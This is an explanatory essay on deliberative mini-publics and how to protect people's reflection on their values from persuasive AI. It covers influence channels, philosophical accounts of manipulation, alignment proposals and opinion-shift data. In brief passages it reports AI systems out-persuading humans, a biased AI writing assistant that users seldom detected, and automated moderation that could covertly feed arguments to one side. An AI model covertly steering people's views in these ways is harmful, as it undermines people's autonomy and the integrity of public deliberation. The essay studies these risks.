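# Designing protected settings for human value reflection in an age of persuasive AI

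## What a mini-public is and where outside influence can enter

A deliberative mini-public is a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement on it. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles a wider population. Governments, researchers and civil-society groups convene mini-publics to find out what people would think about a question if they had the time and information to consider it. Ancient Athens filled public posts by lot, but the modern forms date from the 1970s, when Peter Dienel in Germany and Ned Crosby in the United States started small citizen panels on subjects such as urban planning and health care (Grönlund and Setälä, *Deliberative mini-publics*). *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) reserves the name for events whose members represent the population as far as possible and reach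 their conclusions only after receiving information and discussing it openly.

A setting built to help people think can also be used to steer them. Members often arrive knowing little about the subject, and someone else has usually chosen the question, the reading, the experts and the facilitator. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025) reviews a line of criticism that the skilled facilitation and expert testimony members depend on for good discussion also give powerful interests a way to influence them. The problem is more pressing now that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text conversation (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

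### One participant in a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin conceived the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports that more than 150 have been held since then, in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. A hypothetical bus driver who takes part in a poll on energy policy can illustrate the procedure.

A polling team selects potential participants by drawing a random sample of the population, a method called sortition. Organisers often add quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. An interviewer first surveys each person, perhaps asking how strongly they agree that the state should build nuclear power stations. People receive an invitation to spend a weekend discussing the subject only after answering, so the organisers also have answers from those who decline and can check whether people who attend think differently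 from those who don't.

Before the event she receives a briefing booklet with the arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers also publish it so outsiders can check it for bias. Some polls give participants another questionnaire when they arrive, as Fishkin and Luskin explained just before the Tomorrow's Europe poll.

At the venue she joins 200 to 300 others, and the organisers assign her at random to a small group with a trained moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises the moderator's rules. Moderators encourage everyone to talk and intervene as little as they can. They express no opinions, take no show of hands, add no outside information and do not push for consensus. They also do not correct false statements, which keeps them from becoming an authority on the subject but lets an error stand until a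 participant, the booklet or an expert corrects it.

Her group also writes questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians, who answer them in front of everyone. The weekend alternates between group discussions and panel sessions. At the end, she fills in the original questionnaire again, confidentially. The participants don't sign a joint statement, because the designers worry about group pressure.

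The result is the difference between the two sets of answers. In a 2009 poll in Poznań, Poland, on the future of a football stadium, the share of participants who wanted a private operator to run it commercially rose from 28 to 48 percent, while the share who wanted the city to finance it fell from 27 to 7 percent. Stanford University presents such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed. That interpretation depends on what happened between the questionnaires. A fair briefing and a slanted one could both produce a 20-point shift, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone which kind participants received.

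Many polls now take place online. On Stanford's platform, a program replaces the moderator. It keeps a visible queue of speakers and, in the events that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers, limits each turn to 45 seconds. The group can vote to move on to the next item. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, report that more than 30,000 people took part in discussions on it between 2018 and 2025.

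### How a citizens' assembly differs

Serving in a citizens' assembly is more demanding than taking part in a deliberative poll. According to Grönlund and Setälä, an assembly typically has 50 to 160 members and meets for 20 to 30 days over a series of weekends, while a deliberative poll lasts two or three days. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020. Assembly members write policy recommendations and normally vote on them in public, so a member who changes her mind may have to do so in front of the people she has been arguing with. In a deliberative poll, the others in her group never have to find out how she answered.

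Specialists disagree about whether a mini-public should end with a joint recommendation or a private questionnaire. Farrell and colleagues hold that polling members is not enough, and that the group should produce a recommendation that includes their reasons. A government can respond to reasons more easily than to a percentage. But a group that must agree on a text has to bargain over the wording, which can expose members to pressure that a private questionnaire largely prevents.

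Assemblies can also carry more political weight than deliberative polls. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent body of citizens chosen by lot has worked with the regional parliament since 2019. It cannot make law, but parliament must consider its recommendations and justify any rejection. Polls can have a formal role too, as in Mongolia, where the law requires a deliberative poll as part of amending the constitution. Junius, who describes both arrangements, expects mini-publics to become more attractive targets as they gain influence.

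### The Snohomish County assembly

A small case from 2026 in Washington State shows how a mini-public works. In 2025, the radio station KNKX and its partner Cascade PBS reported that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 people and is in the Seattle area, then backed an assembly on how the county should use AI. The nonprofit Civic Genius ran it over three weekends in May and June 2026.

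The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes how Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and used software to draw a representative group of 40 residents. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 attended on the first day and 29 at the end, which explains why accounts of the assembly's size differ. Members received $500 for about 40 hours. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Among other things, they asked the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with an AI system and to leave final decisions to humans.

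### Seven channels of influence

Junius groups the opportunities for capture by stage. Capture here means that an organiser, sponsor or interest group controls a process and bends the result toward its own aims. It can begin with the agenda, work through facilitators, experts or participants during the sessions, and continue when officials receive and carry out the recommendations. This scheme covers deliberate interference, but people in a group also influence one another without anyone planning it. A full list that includes this influence has seven entries, most of which can be illustrated with examples from Snohomish.

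1. The choice of participants. Organisers decide which address lists to use and which traits to balance, and the people they invite decide whether to reply. Civic Genius hand-delivered about 250 further letters to social service organisations and care providers, to reach residents without a permanent address. A group can still match the county on age and sex while leaning one way on AI.

2. The question. The remit settles what members may usefully discuss. One member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept turning the talk away from the environmental cost of data centres, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). The head of Civic Genius replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Both descriptions may be accurate, which is what makes a narrow remit hard to judge from outside.

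3. The evidence. The speakers included university professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county staff. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and several members regretted that they could not question the people for whom they were writing policy. Another speaker heads Civic Marketplace, a company active in public procurement, which later supported Barrett and Greene's article about the assembly. None of this proves a slant. It does mean that leaving a speaker out needs as much justification as letting one in.

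4. Group talk. Members give each other reasons, and they also defer to confident speakers or fall in with the rest of the table.

5. Facilitation. Whoever runs the discussion decides who speaks next and when a subject is closed. Software adds a private version of this power. Stanford's platform can prompt a single participant to speak and suggest an argument that the group has discussed least. The prompt is meant to restore balance, but a less scrupulous operator could use the same device to feed arguments to one side, and the rest of the group would not see it.

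6. The summary and the vote. Somebody has to turn hours of talk into sentences and fix the rule for adopting them. Snohomish required 80 percent support. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or job classes, received 79 percent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short. Members voted anonymously on their phones, yet they could watch the count in real time, so each could see which way the room was leaning. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and KNKX reports that the facilitators agreed, after some back-and-forth, to print them as a separate appendix.

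7. Contact with the outside world. Between weekends members go home, read the news and talk to people with an interest in the outcome. Any of them can also consult a chatbot that the organisers neither chose nor checked. After the last session the traffic runs the other way, and officials can adopt the recommendations they like and leave the rest.

### AI that informs and AI that mediates

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers have usually trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models can have two different roles in a mini-public.

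An AI system that provides information talks with one participant at a time. The bus driver might ask it how a new power station would affect her electricity bill, or ask for the best case against her own view. It influences participants through the evidence they receive, either alongside the booklet and the expert panel or in place of them. Every participant gets the same booklet, and critics can read it beforehand, whereas each conversation with a chatbot is different. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for the influence of language models on users' views, treats deliberative polling as an example of influence that people often consider beneficial, unlike persuasion they regard as manipulative.

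Systems of this kind don't have to supply facts. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment, with a final sample of 1,173 people, in which participants either watched an irrelevant video, reflected without assistance, or talked with an AI "Reflector" before discussing a policy in groups of three. The Reflector was used before the discussion, but people brought any effect it had on their views into the group.

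An AI mediator takes what participants have said and returns a summary, a list of shared points or a draft statement for the group to accept, so its influence enters through facilitation and through the summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes how language models can condense thousands of contributions, translate between participants and find areas of agreement, and argues that none of this requires AI to reach conclusions on people's behalf. That seems about right for translation but is harder to maintain for summaries, because condensing contributions means deciding which ones to drop. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that language models may over-represent majority views when they summarise. Even modest tasks involve such choices, as when researchers have used software to merge the questions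 from many small groups into a short list for the expert panel within minutes of the groups finishing.

### Policy opinions and values

Most evidence on mini-publics concerns opinions about policy, and far less concerns values. Fishkin and Luskin define the deliberative poll as a survey of people who have deliberated on "policy issues or electoral choices". Gelauff and colleagues list 54 online deliberations with at least 100 participants, overwhelmingly on topics such as energy, health care, electoral reform and the regulation of AI.

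Value reflection means examining, and possibly revising, what one cares about, which is different from learning which policy serves it. The bus driver may come to support nuclear power because she has learned that it is safer than she thought, while caring about safety as much as before. Or she may come to think that future generations deserve more weight than she had given them. Her answer on the questionnaire could change by the same amount in either case.

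Some questions come closer to values. In a Hungarian deliberative poll in 2008, the share of participants who agreed that finding a job is one's own responsibility rose from 26 to 44 percent. That could reflect a changed view of what people owe each other or new information about the labour market, and the before-and-after figures are not enough to tell which. Citizens' assemblies have also dealt with same-sex marriage and abortion, which DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* classes among "values-based dilemmas". These assemblies, too, recommend what the law should be, and members with quite different values can support the same recommendation.

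Findings about stadiums and power stations are therefore only indirect evidence about values. People may hold their values more firmly than their opinions on energy policy, in which case a weekend of discussion would move them less. But they may also be easier to sway on values, because they can check a claim about the cost of a power station and have no comparable way to check a claim about what they ought to care about.

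## When a change of values counts as one's own

To protect people while they reflect on their values, we need a way to tell a change worth protecting from one that somebody has engineered. Suppose a retired teacher who has opposed assisted dying all his adult life joins a mini-public on whether to legalise it. There, a widow describes her husband's last weeks with motor neurone disease, and her account moves him deeply. On a scale from 0 (completely against legalisation) to 1 (completely in favour), his answer rises from 0.2 before the event to 0.7 afterwards.

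Whether a person's new view is their own may depend on whether it is closer to what they would think after considering everything (the outcome standard), on how they came to hold it (the process standard), or on whether they later approve of the change (the endorsement standard). These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

### The outcome standard

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, give the outcome standard an exact form. They posit that each person has a full-consideration attitude on each issue, which is the attitude he or she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. By definition, it is also the attitude that best fits the person's values and interests. The "appropriateness" of an actual attitude is its closeness to this ideal:

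appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

Both attitudes lie between 0 and 1, so appropriateness is 1 when they match and 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale. If the teacher's full-consideration attitude is 0.8, the event raised the appropriateness of his view from 0.4 to 0.9. If his full-consideration attitude is 0.3, the same event lowered the appropriateness from 0.9 to 0.6.

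Nobody can find out which of these happened, because nobody has unlimited information or time. Political scientists have tried to simulate what people would think if they were fully informed, usually by assigning each person the opinions of better-informed people from a similar background. This works only if the two groups differ in knowledge but not in values. Someone who has read widely about assisted dying, for example, may have had different values before they began reading. Luskin and colleagues call such estimates tricky and use the full-consideration attitude only as a concept to reason with.

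A further problem arises when values themselves change. If the widow taught the teacher that palliative care doesn't relieve every patient, he is applying his old values to a new fact, and his full-consideration attitude hasn't changed. But if he now gives more weight to relieving suffering and less to the sanctity of life, he has one full-consideration attitude for his old values and another for his new ones, and the formula provides no way to choose between them. Luskin and colleagues also allow that people may come to see their existing values more clearly, which an observer would find hard to distinguish from acquiring new ones.

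The concept still helps us judge which kinds of discussion are likely to do good. Luskin and colleagues expect people who weigh arguments with an open mind to move toward their full-consideration attitudes, because they take in more accurate and balanced information than they meet in daily life. There is much less reason to expect this when people change their views to win approval or avoid a disagreement. Organisers can't observe full-consideration attitudes, so in practice they have to look at how a change came about, for example by checking whether a briefing was accurate and balanced.

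### The process standard

The process standard counts the change as the teacher's own if he made it for reasons he could inspect and nobody deceived him or bypassed his judgement. Applying the standard requires an account of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last substantively revised in March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families.

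Most everyday manipulation leaves its target thinking. Someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip, for example, may deliberate about it for days. The common view of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason misses such cases, though it would fit subliminal advertising if that worked as well as people imagine. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a hard case for this definition, since the parent knows exactly what is going on. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would then cover graphic warnings about smoking and even a request to imagine oneself in another person's place.

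Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential account. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that apply to them, for example by causing a false belief, an exaggerated fear, or attention to something that hardly matters. Iago does all of this to Othello. But nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail can work without trickery.

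Those cases fit better with the view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Simple misdirection is harder to explain on this view, because the victim feels no pressure. Some philosophers say that either trickery or pressure is enough for manipulation, which covers the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common.

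More recent accounts try to do better:

- Noggle (2025) argues that all manipulation induces a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. But a parent who buys the phone may reasonably have decided that a quiet house is worth the money, and the nagging still looks manipulative.
- Michael Klenk locates manipulation in carelessness: the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons to the other person. Dressing smartly for a job interview is awkward for this view. Few candidates ask whether a suit gives the employer a reason to hire them, and few people would call the suit manipulative.
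- Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that a strict definition is possible and asks how closely an influence resembles clear cases. That leaves a wide grey area. Cohen also counts some harmless acts as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to put an insecure person at ease.

On most of these accounts, the widow's testimony isn't manipulative just because it is moving. Sorrow is an appropriate response to a painful death, and it may help the teacher grasp something he had known only abstractly. How she was chosen to speak matters more. If the organisers interviewed twelve bereaved relatives and picked the most affecting story, knowing that such deaths are rare, they tricked him into overestimating how common those deaths are. The influence was also partly hidden, because he never learned about the other eleven relatives. If she then joined his discussion group and he felt unable to disagree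 without hurting her, he was also under pressure, even if nobody intended it.

Philosophers who favour the trickery account disagree about whether the organisers would count as manipulators if they sincerely but wrongly believed that her husband's death was typical. Some say manipulators must themselves regard the belief or emotion they induce as faulty, while others require only that it be faulty.

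Intention is even harder to identify when software is involved. A program might try many versions of a message and keep whichever wins the most votes. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, deny that the program manipulates anyone, or blame the designers for not taking enough care.

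Organisers can act before philosophers settle this question. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem. Without defining manipulation, a mini-public can ban false statements, publish how it chose its witnesses and stop members from shaming dissenters, so the process standard is the easiest of the three to apply. Its weakness is that an honest and open process can still lead someone to a view he would have rejected with another month to think.

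### The endorsement standard

If the teacher says six months later that he is glad he changed his mind, the change meets the endorsement standard. The standard is appealing because it leaves the judgement to him. It has also become a goal for software designers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes AI tools meant to help people make decisions they would endorse, including recommender systems trained on users' considered values instead of short-term engagement.

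A person whose values have changed judges the change using his new values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it might regard it as brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it helped her see the truth. A manipulator who changes someone's values therefore also gets their approval of the change, so approval alone can't show whether the person gained an insight or had the new values imposed on them.

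People may also approve of their present values without realising that those values have shifted. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) criticises accounts that consider only whether people endorse their current motives, not how they acquired them. It proposes, as a minimum condition, that people must be able to become aware of a shift in their values, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits with who they are. People are often poor at noticing changes in their own opinions, and they can also miss what influenced them. The paper cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with a biased AI writing assistant. Only 10 percent detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent when it went against it.

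Organisers can make the test harder to pass. They could show the teacher his original answer, tell him how they chose the widow and who else they might have invited, and ask whether he still approves. Many manipulative tactics rely on the target not knowing about them, so approval given after this disclosure is better evidence than approval given without it. It isn't conclusive, because someone whose values have changed completely may no longer mind how they changed. Letting his earlier self decide wouldn't help either, since a man who has opposed assisted dying for decades might reject any change, however well reasoned. The most workable arrangement is probably to judge the process first and use informed approval as a check on it.

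### The case for protecting reflection

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have faced a larger version of this problem. Designers who want a very powerful AI system to act on human values need to decide whether that means the values people have today or the ones they would reach after more thought.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed using the values people would reach. According to LessWrong's summary, also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had developed further together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge. The result resembles a full-consideration attitude for a whole species, but it covers values as well as policies, and a machine works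 it out.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose that people do the reflecting themselves. In what they call the long reflection, humanity would first make itself reasonably safe from catastrophe. It would then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what it values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems.

Taking time to reflect is difficult if rivals use that time to get ahead. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, addresses this problem in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. By deliberation he means thinking about what we want, learning, talking and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people toward whatever views help them win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt even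 economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano instead proposes letting their AI systems compete for them. The systems would earn money, defend their owners and shield them from the effects of the competition. Once Alice and Bob had worked out what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources gained.

The plan depends on AI systems that reliably serve their owners, and Christiano acknowledges a gap in it. Alice and Bob need each other's arguments and experience to reflect well, but in any conversation either could mislead the other or exploit the other's fears. They could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but Christiano doubts that there is a clean solution. A mini-public has the same problem on a small scale. It can take people out of a political campaign for a few weekends,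 but they still have to listen to one another and to witnesses whom someone has selected.

### No neutral way to reflect

Carlsmith argues that careful reflection may not always lead a person to the same values, which would make these proposals harder to defend. There are many ways to idealise someone, such as giving her more information, more intelligence or a panel of copies of herself to argue with, and they could produce different values. Humans don't have a fixed list of ultimate goals that a good procedure could read out. On the view Carlsmith is examining, a person should value whatever the procedure produces, so there is no independent answer to check the result against.

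Each of three ways to choose a procedure has a problem. One is to choose whichever procedure gives people all the facts, but facts alone don't settle how to weigh conflicting intuitions, and the result may depend on which book someone reads first. Another is to use the procedure a person already favours, but people are often torn about how to decide such things, and their preferred method could itself be a mistake. The third, asking which procedure an idealised version of the person would choose, is circular because someone must first decide how to idealise her.

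Carlsmith considers the hope that different procedures for reflecting on one's values will converge, or at least overlap. Some choices, such as devoting one's life to eating bricks, are mistakes by almost any reasonable method, since few plausible versions of anyone would make them. For other choices, he suggests treating imagined wiser selves as advisers. People can listen to them but must still choose which to trust.

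The teacher's case contains small choices of this kind. If a palliative-care doctor had spoken after the widow instead of before her, the teacher might have finished at 0.4. Organisers can vary the order between groups to test whether it matters, but they can't learn from the results which order is right. Given Carlsmith's argument, they have good grounds for excluding bad procedures but much weaker grounds for calling any one ideal.

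That matters for Christiano's proposal, because whoever builds the shield must decide which messages are argument and which are manipulation. Their assumptions could become entrenched simply because the people inside never hear them seriously challenged. Christiano accepts that any version would benefit some people at others' expense. For example, limits on political advertising hurt people with money to spend on it, which gives them a reason to use their influence before the limits take effect.

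He also sees a danger in removing competition altogether. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses ground to communities that understand the world better. If it were protected from competition, it could reach absurd conclusions and still keep its resources. The discussion of Christiano's proposal raises the possibility that human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. Organisers should therefore protect participants from pressure but stay open to criticism themselves, letting outsiders inspect and challenge the rules even if they can't lobby the members.

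### Can an AI adviser reason with someone as an equal?

Some philosophers hope that AI could help people reflect without imposing values on them. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, describes an AI adviser that models both who the user is now and who they want to become, and gives advice intended to narrow the gap. If the user rejects the adviser's picture of their values, the model may be wrong, their values may have changed, or they may be making excuses for failing to live up to values they still hold. Any of these could be true of a lapsed vegetarian who announces that she never cared much about animals.

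Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work out the answer together, with both giving reasons and open to challenge, a process he calls co-reasoning. The adviser doesn't overrule the user, but it also doesn't update its model every time the user says something new. It expects more justification for a change that is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated than for a small one with a clear cause. The teacher's change of view is abrupt and significant, and he and the adviser would have to discuss whether one widow's testimony is enough to motivate it.

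Matthieu Queloz objects in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that the user and the adviser have unequal power in this discussion. The adviser can point out that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's statement is an outlier. That doesn't make the adviser right, but few people could match its memory or check its analysis. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives offered the same evidence, or if the user found the same pattern in his own diaries, he should take it seriously.

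The reply is convincing about what the teacher used to think, but less so about what he should think now, because every real change of mind is an outlier at first. Friends can also disagree with one another, and he can read a diary himself, whereas an adviser may show him only its own selection from thousands of records. Lang recognises that people tend to give machines too much authority, and that someone who accepts a false claim about his values may come to live by it.

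A related objection is that an adviser can only extrapolate from a person's past, while some choices are that person's to make. Lang quotes Queloz's remark that a personalised system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025) extends the argument to general-purpose advisers, on the grounds that no adviser can simply calculate the answer to a new case from the old ones if the truth about what matters doesn't form a neat system. Lang agrees that AI shouldn't relieve people of the burden of choosing, and says that co-reasoning leaves the choice with them.

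The two philosophers also disagree about how much power the adviser's maker would keep. Lang argues that an adviser that takes information only from its user leaves outsiders little room to interfere, except through the basic assumptions its designers build in about logic, evidence and how values change. That exception is large, because the theory of value change determines whether the adviser treats the teacher's new view as growth or as a lapse. Lang doesn't think users can be free to revise this theory, because an adviser that approved the revision would undermine the theory it had used to approve it. He suggests that designers disclose such assumptions.

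Queloz wants stronger political constraints, including making it a priority to prevent domination and giving the public a right to contest the norms advisers follow. Lang supports both but has reservations about how far democratic control should go. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, favours decentralised AI agents that help people seek the truth, which would at least prevent a single company or government from steering everyone in the same direction. But a mini-public would probably give all its members the same adviser. In that setting, it would be safer for the adviser to show the teacher his earlier statements, with their dates and context, and let him decide whether he has lapsed or changed his mind.

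## How far opinions move in deliberation, and what moves them

To tell whether a mini-public has steered its members, we need to know how far opinions move in an ordinary one, and how far they would have moved without it. People's answers to the same survey change over time for many reasons, including news events and not having thought much about the question the first time. The more careful studies therefore include a control group, whose members answer the same questionnaires but don't read the briefing or join the discussions.

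### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, called America in One Room, was a deliberative poll with a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before and after the weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members.

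Some of the shifts were very large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. Republican support for DACA, a programme protecting people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 percent. Democrats moved on expensive economic proposals, with their support for a $15 federal minimum wage falling from 83 to 59 percent, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). The control group's opinions hardly changed.

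The two parties ended up closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals, but not always because they moved toward each other. On refugees, support for cuts fell in both parties, and the gap narrowed because it fell more among Republicans (from an average of 7.1 to 4.7) than among Democrats (from 3.3 to 2.4). On the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, the gap widened slightly.

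People who began at the extremes seem to have moved furthest. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.5 afterwards. That drop should be discounted somewhat, because someone at the top of a scale can only move down, and a person who picks 10 in a strong mood will often pick a lower number next time. The control group provides a check on this. When Fishkin and colleagues compared participants with the control group, almost all the changes on immigration remained statistically significant.

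### How long the changes lasted

The organisers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months later. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combine the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

| Issue area | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
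| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

More than two-thirds of the shift on immigration had disappeared, along with most of the shifts on foreign policy and the economy. After accounting for changes in the control group, the long-term effects on policy views appear to vanish, even on health care, which at first looks like an exception. Warmer feelings toward the other party mostly faded too. Among Republicans with the strongest policy views, the average rating of Democrats had risen from 5 to 29 on a 100-point scale over the weekend.

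Shifts in opinion can start to fade well before ten months. In a later America in One Room poll, on democratic reform, Republican support for letting people register to vote online rose from 30 to 48 percent but had fallen to 38 percent three months later.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* argues that this fading doesn't matter much for public consultation, whose purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. A government can act on that judgement even if participants later return to their earlier views. Fading matters more for someone reflecting on their own values, who presumably wants a conclusion that lasts. But it doesn't prove that the original change was shallow. Participants may have forgotten good arguments, or returned to friends and news sources that gave them only one side. They may also have said what others in the room seemed to expect, then gone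 back to their own view after leaving. The surveys can't distinguish these explanations.

One difference, in voting intention, did last. In October 2020, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with less than 4 points in the control group. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* attributes this to a "civic awakening". Participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and knew more about which party controlled each chamber of Congress. The effect was concentrated among people whose policy scores were slightly liberal. Such people might well become more likely to vote for the candidate closer to their views once they start paying attention.

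The effect is surprisingly large for one weekend, and people willing to travel to Dallas may have differed from the control group in ways that no survey recorded. To test for this, the researchers modelled how control-group members voted, using their background, policy views and initial opinions of both candidates. Participants still favoured Biden more than the model predicted. Dropout from the later surveys also didn't make the two groups less alike. These checks make selection a less likely explanation, but they can't rule it out.

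The weekend was about policies, but if the effect is real, its most durable result was a change in something else, which an exit questionnaire limited to the agenda would have missed.

### Who moved, and past whom

Averages can't show whether everyone shifted a little in the same direction or people changed places. *Beyond Polarization* measures opinion mixing, the degree to which discussion changes who holds a stronger or weaker view than whom. It uses Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. To calculate tau, take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one with the higher rating before the discussion still has the higher rating afterwards. Then:

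tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank, 0 if as many pairs of people have switched order as have kept it, and −1 if the whole ranking has reversed. Many people give identical ratings, so the researchers break ties consistently by adding a tiny random number to each person's answers, using the same number both times.

Suppose five people, Ann to Eve, rate a proposal before a discussion, and consider two ways it might go:

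| | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee | Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After, if they squeeze together | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| After, if they reshuffle | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

In both cases the average stays at 5 and the variance, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, falls from 10 to 2.5, so those figures alone can't distinguish the two. When the five squeeze together, each person moves halfway to the average, all ten pairs keep their order, and tau is (10 − 0) / 10 = 1. When they reshuffle, four pairs reverse (Ann passes Bob and Dee, and Cal passes Dee and Eve), and tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

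We'd expect opinions to move closer together if people were edging toward the middle to fit in. Reshuffling means that the discussion, or something else, affected people differently.

*Beyond Polarization* applies the measure to two online deliberative polls run with Meta, both using Stanford's automated moderator. The 2022 poll, on bullying and safety in virtual reality, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and 6,101 controls. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants in four countries and 1,094 controls. Tau was lower for participants than for controls on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023, so deliberation reliably increased mixing.

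Deliberation only slightly increased how often people changed order relative to one another. The median tau in 2022 was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, and in 2023 it was 0.327 and 0.385. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) / 2, so in 2022 about 38 of every 100 pairs of participants changed order, compared with 35 of every 100 pairs of controls. In 2023, the figures were 34 and 31. Controls, who only filled in the survey twice, changed order almost as often, which suggests that many first answers to unfamiliar questions are close to guesses.

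The control group is just as important for interpreting agreement, because without one an organiser could easily credit the discussion with changes that came from answering the survey again. Among controls in 2022, variance fell on 69 of the 71 questions, so repeating the survey was enough to bring opinions slightly closer together. Among people who deliberated, variance rose on 28 questions and fell on 43 that year, and rose on only 4 of 44 in 2023. People with high or low initial ratings also tended to move toward the average, but they did so nearly as much in the control groups.

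*Beyond Polarization* takes the extra mixing as a sign that participants reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together. That is plausible, but mixing doesn't prove good reasoning. Confusion would also lower tau, because people who answer at random end up in a random order. Conformity can lower it too, if people conform to the views of different groups. For example, if everyone follows the most confident speaker in their small group, someone who began at 4 might finish at 8 because that speaker favours the proposal, while someone in another group who began at 6 finishes at 3 because the speaker there opposes it. Their order has reversed without either of them weighing any arguments. The 2022 poll had more than 2,000 small groups, and the researchers calculated tau across all the participants together, so they could not have distinguished this pattern from thoughtful disagreement.

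A high tau isn't proof of conformity either. If a group learns that a proposed bridge will cost twice as much as expected, everyone's support may fall by a similar amount for a good reason.

### Reading the briefing and talking about it

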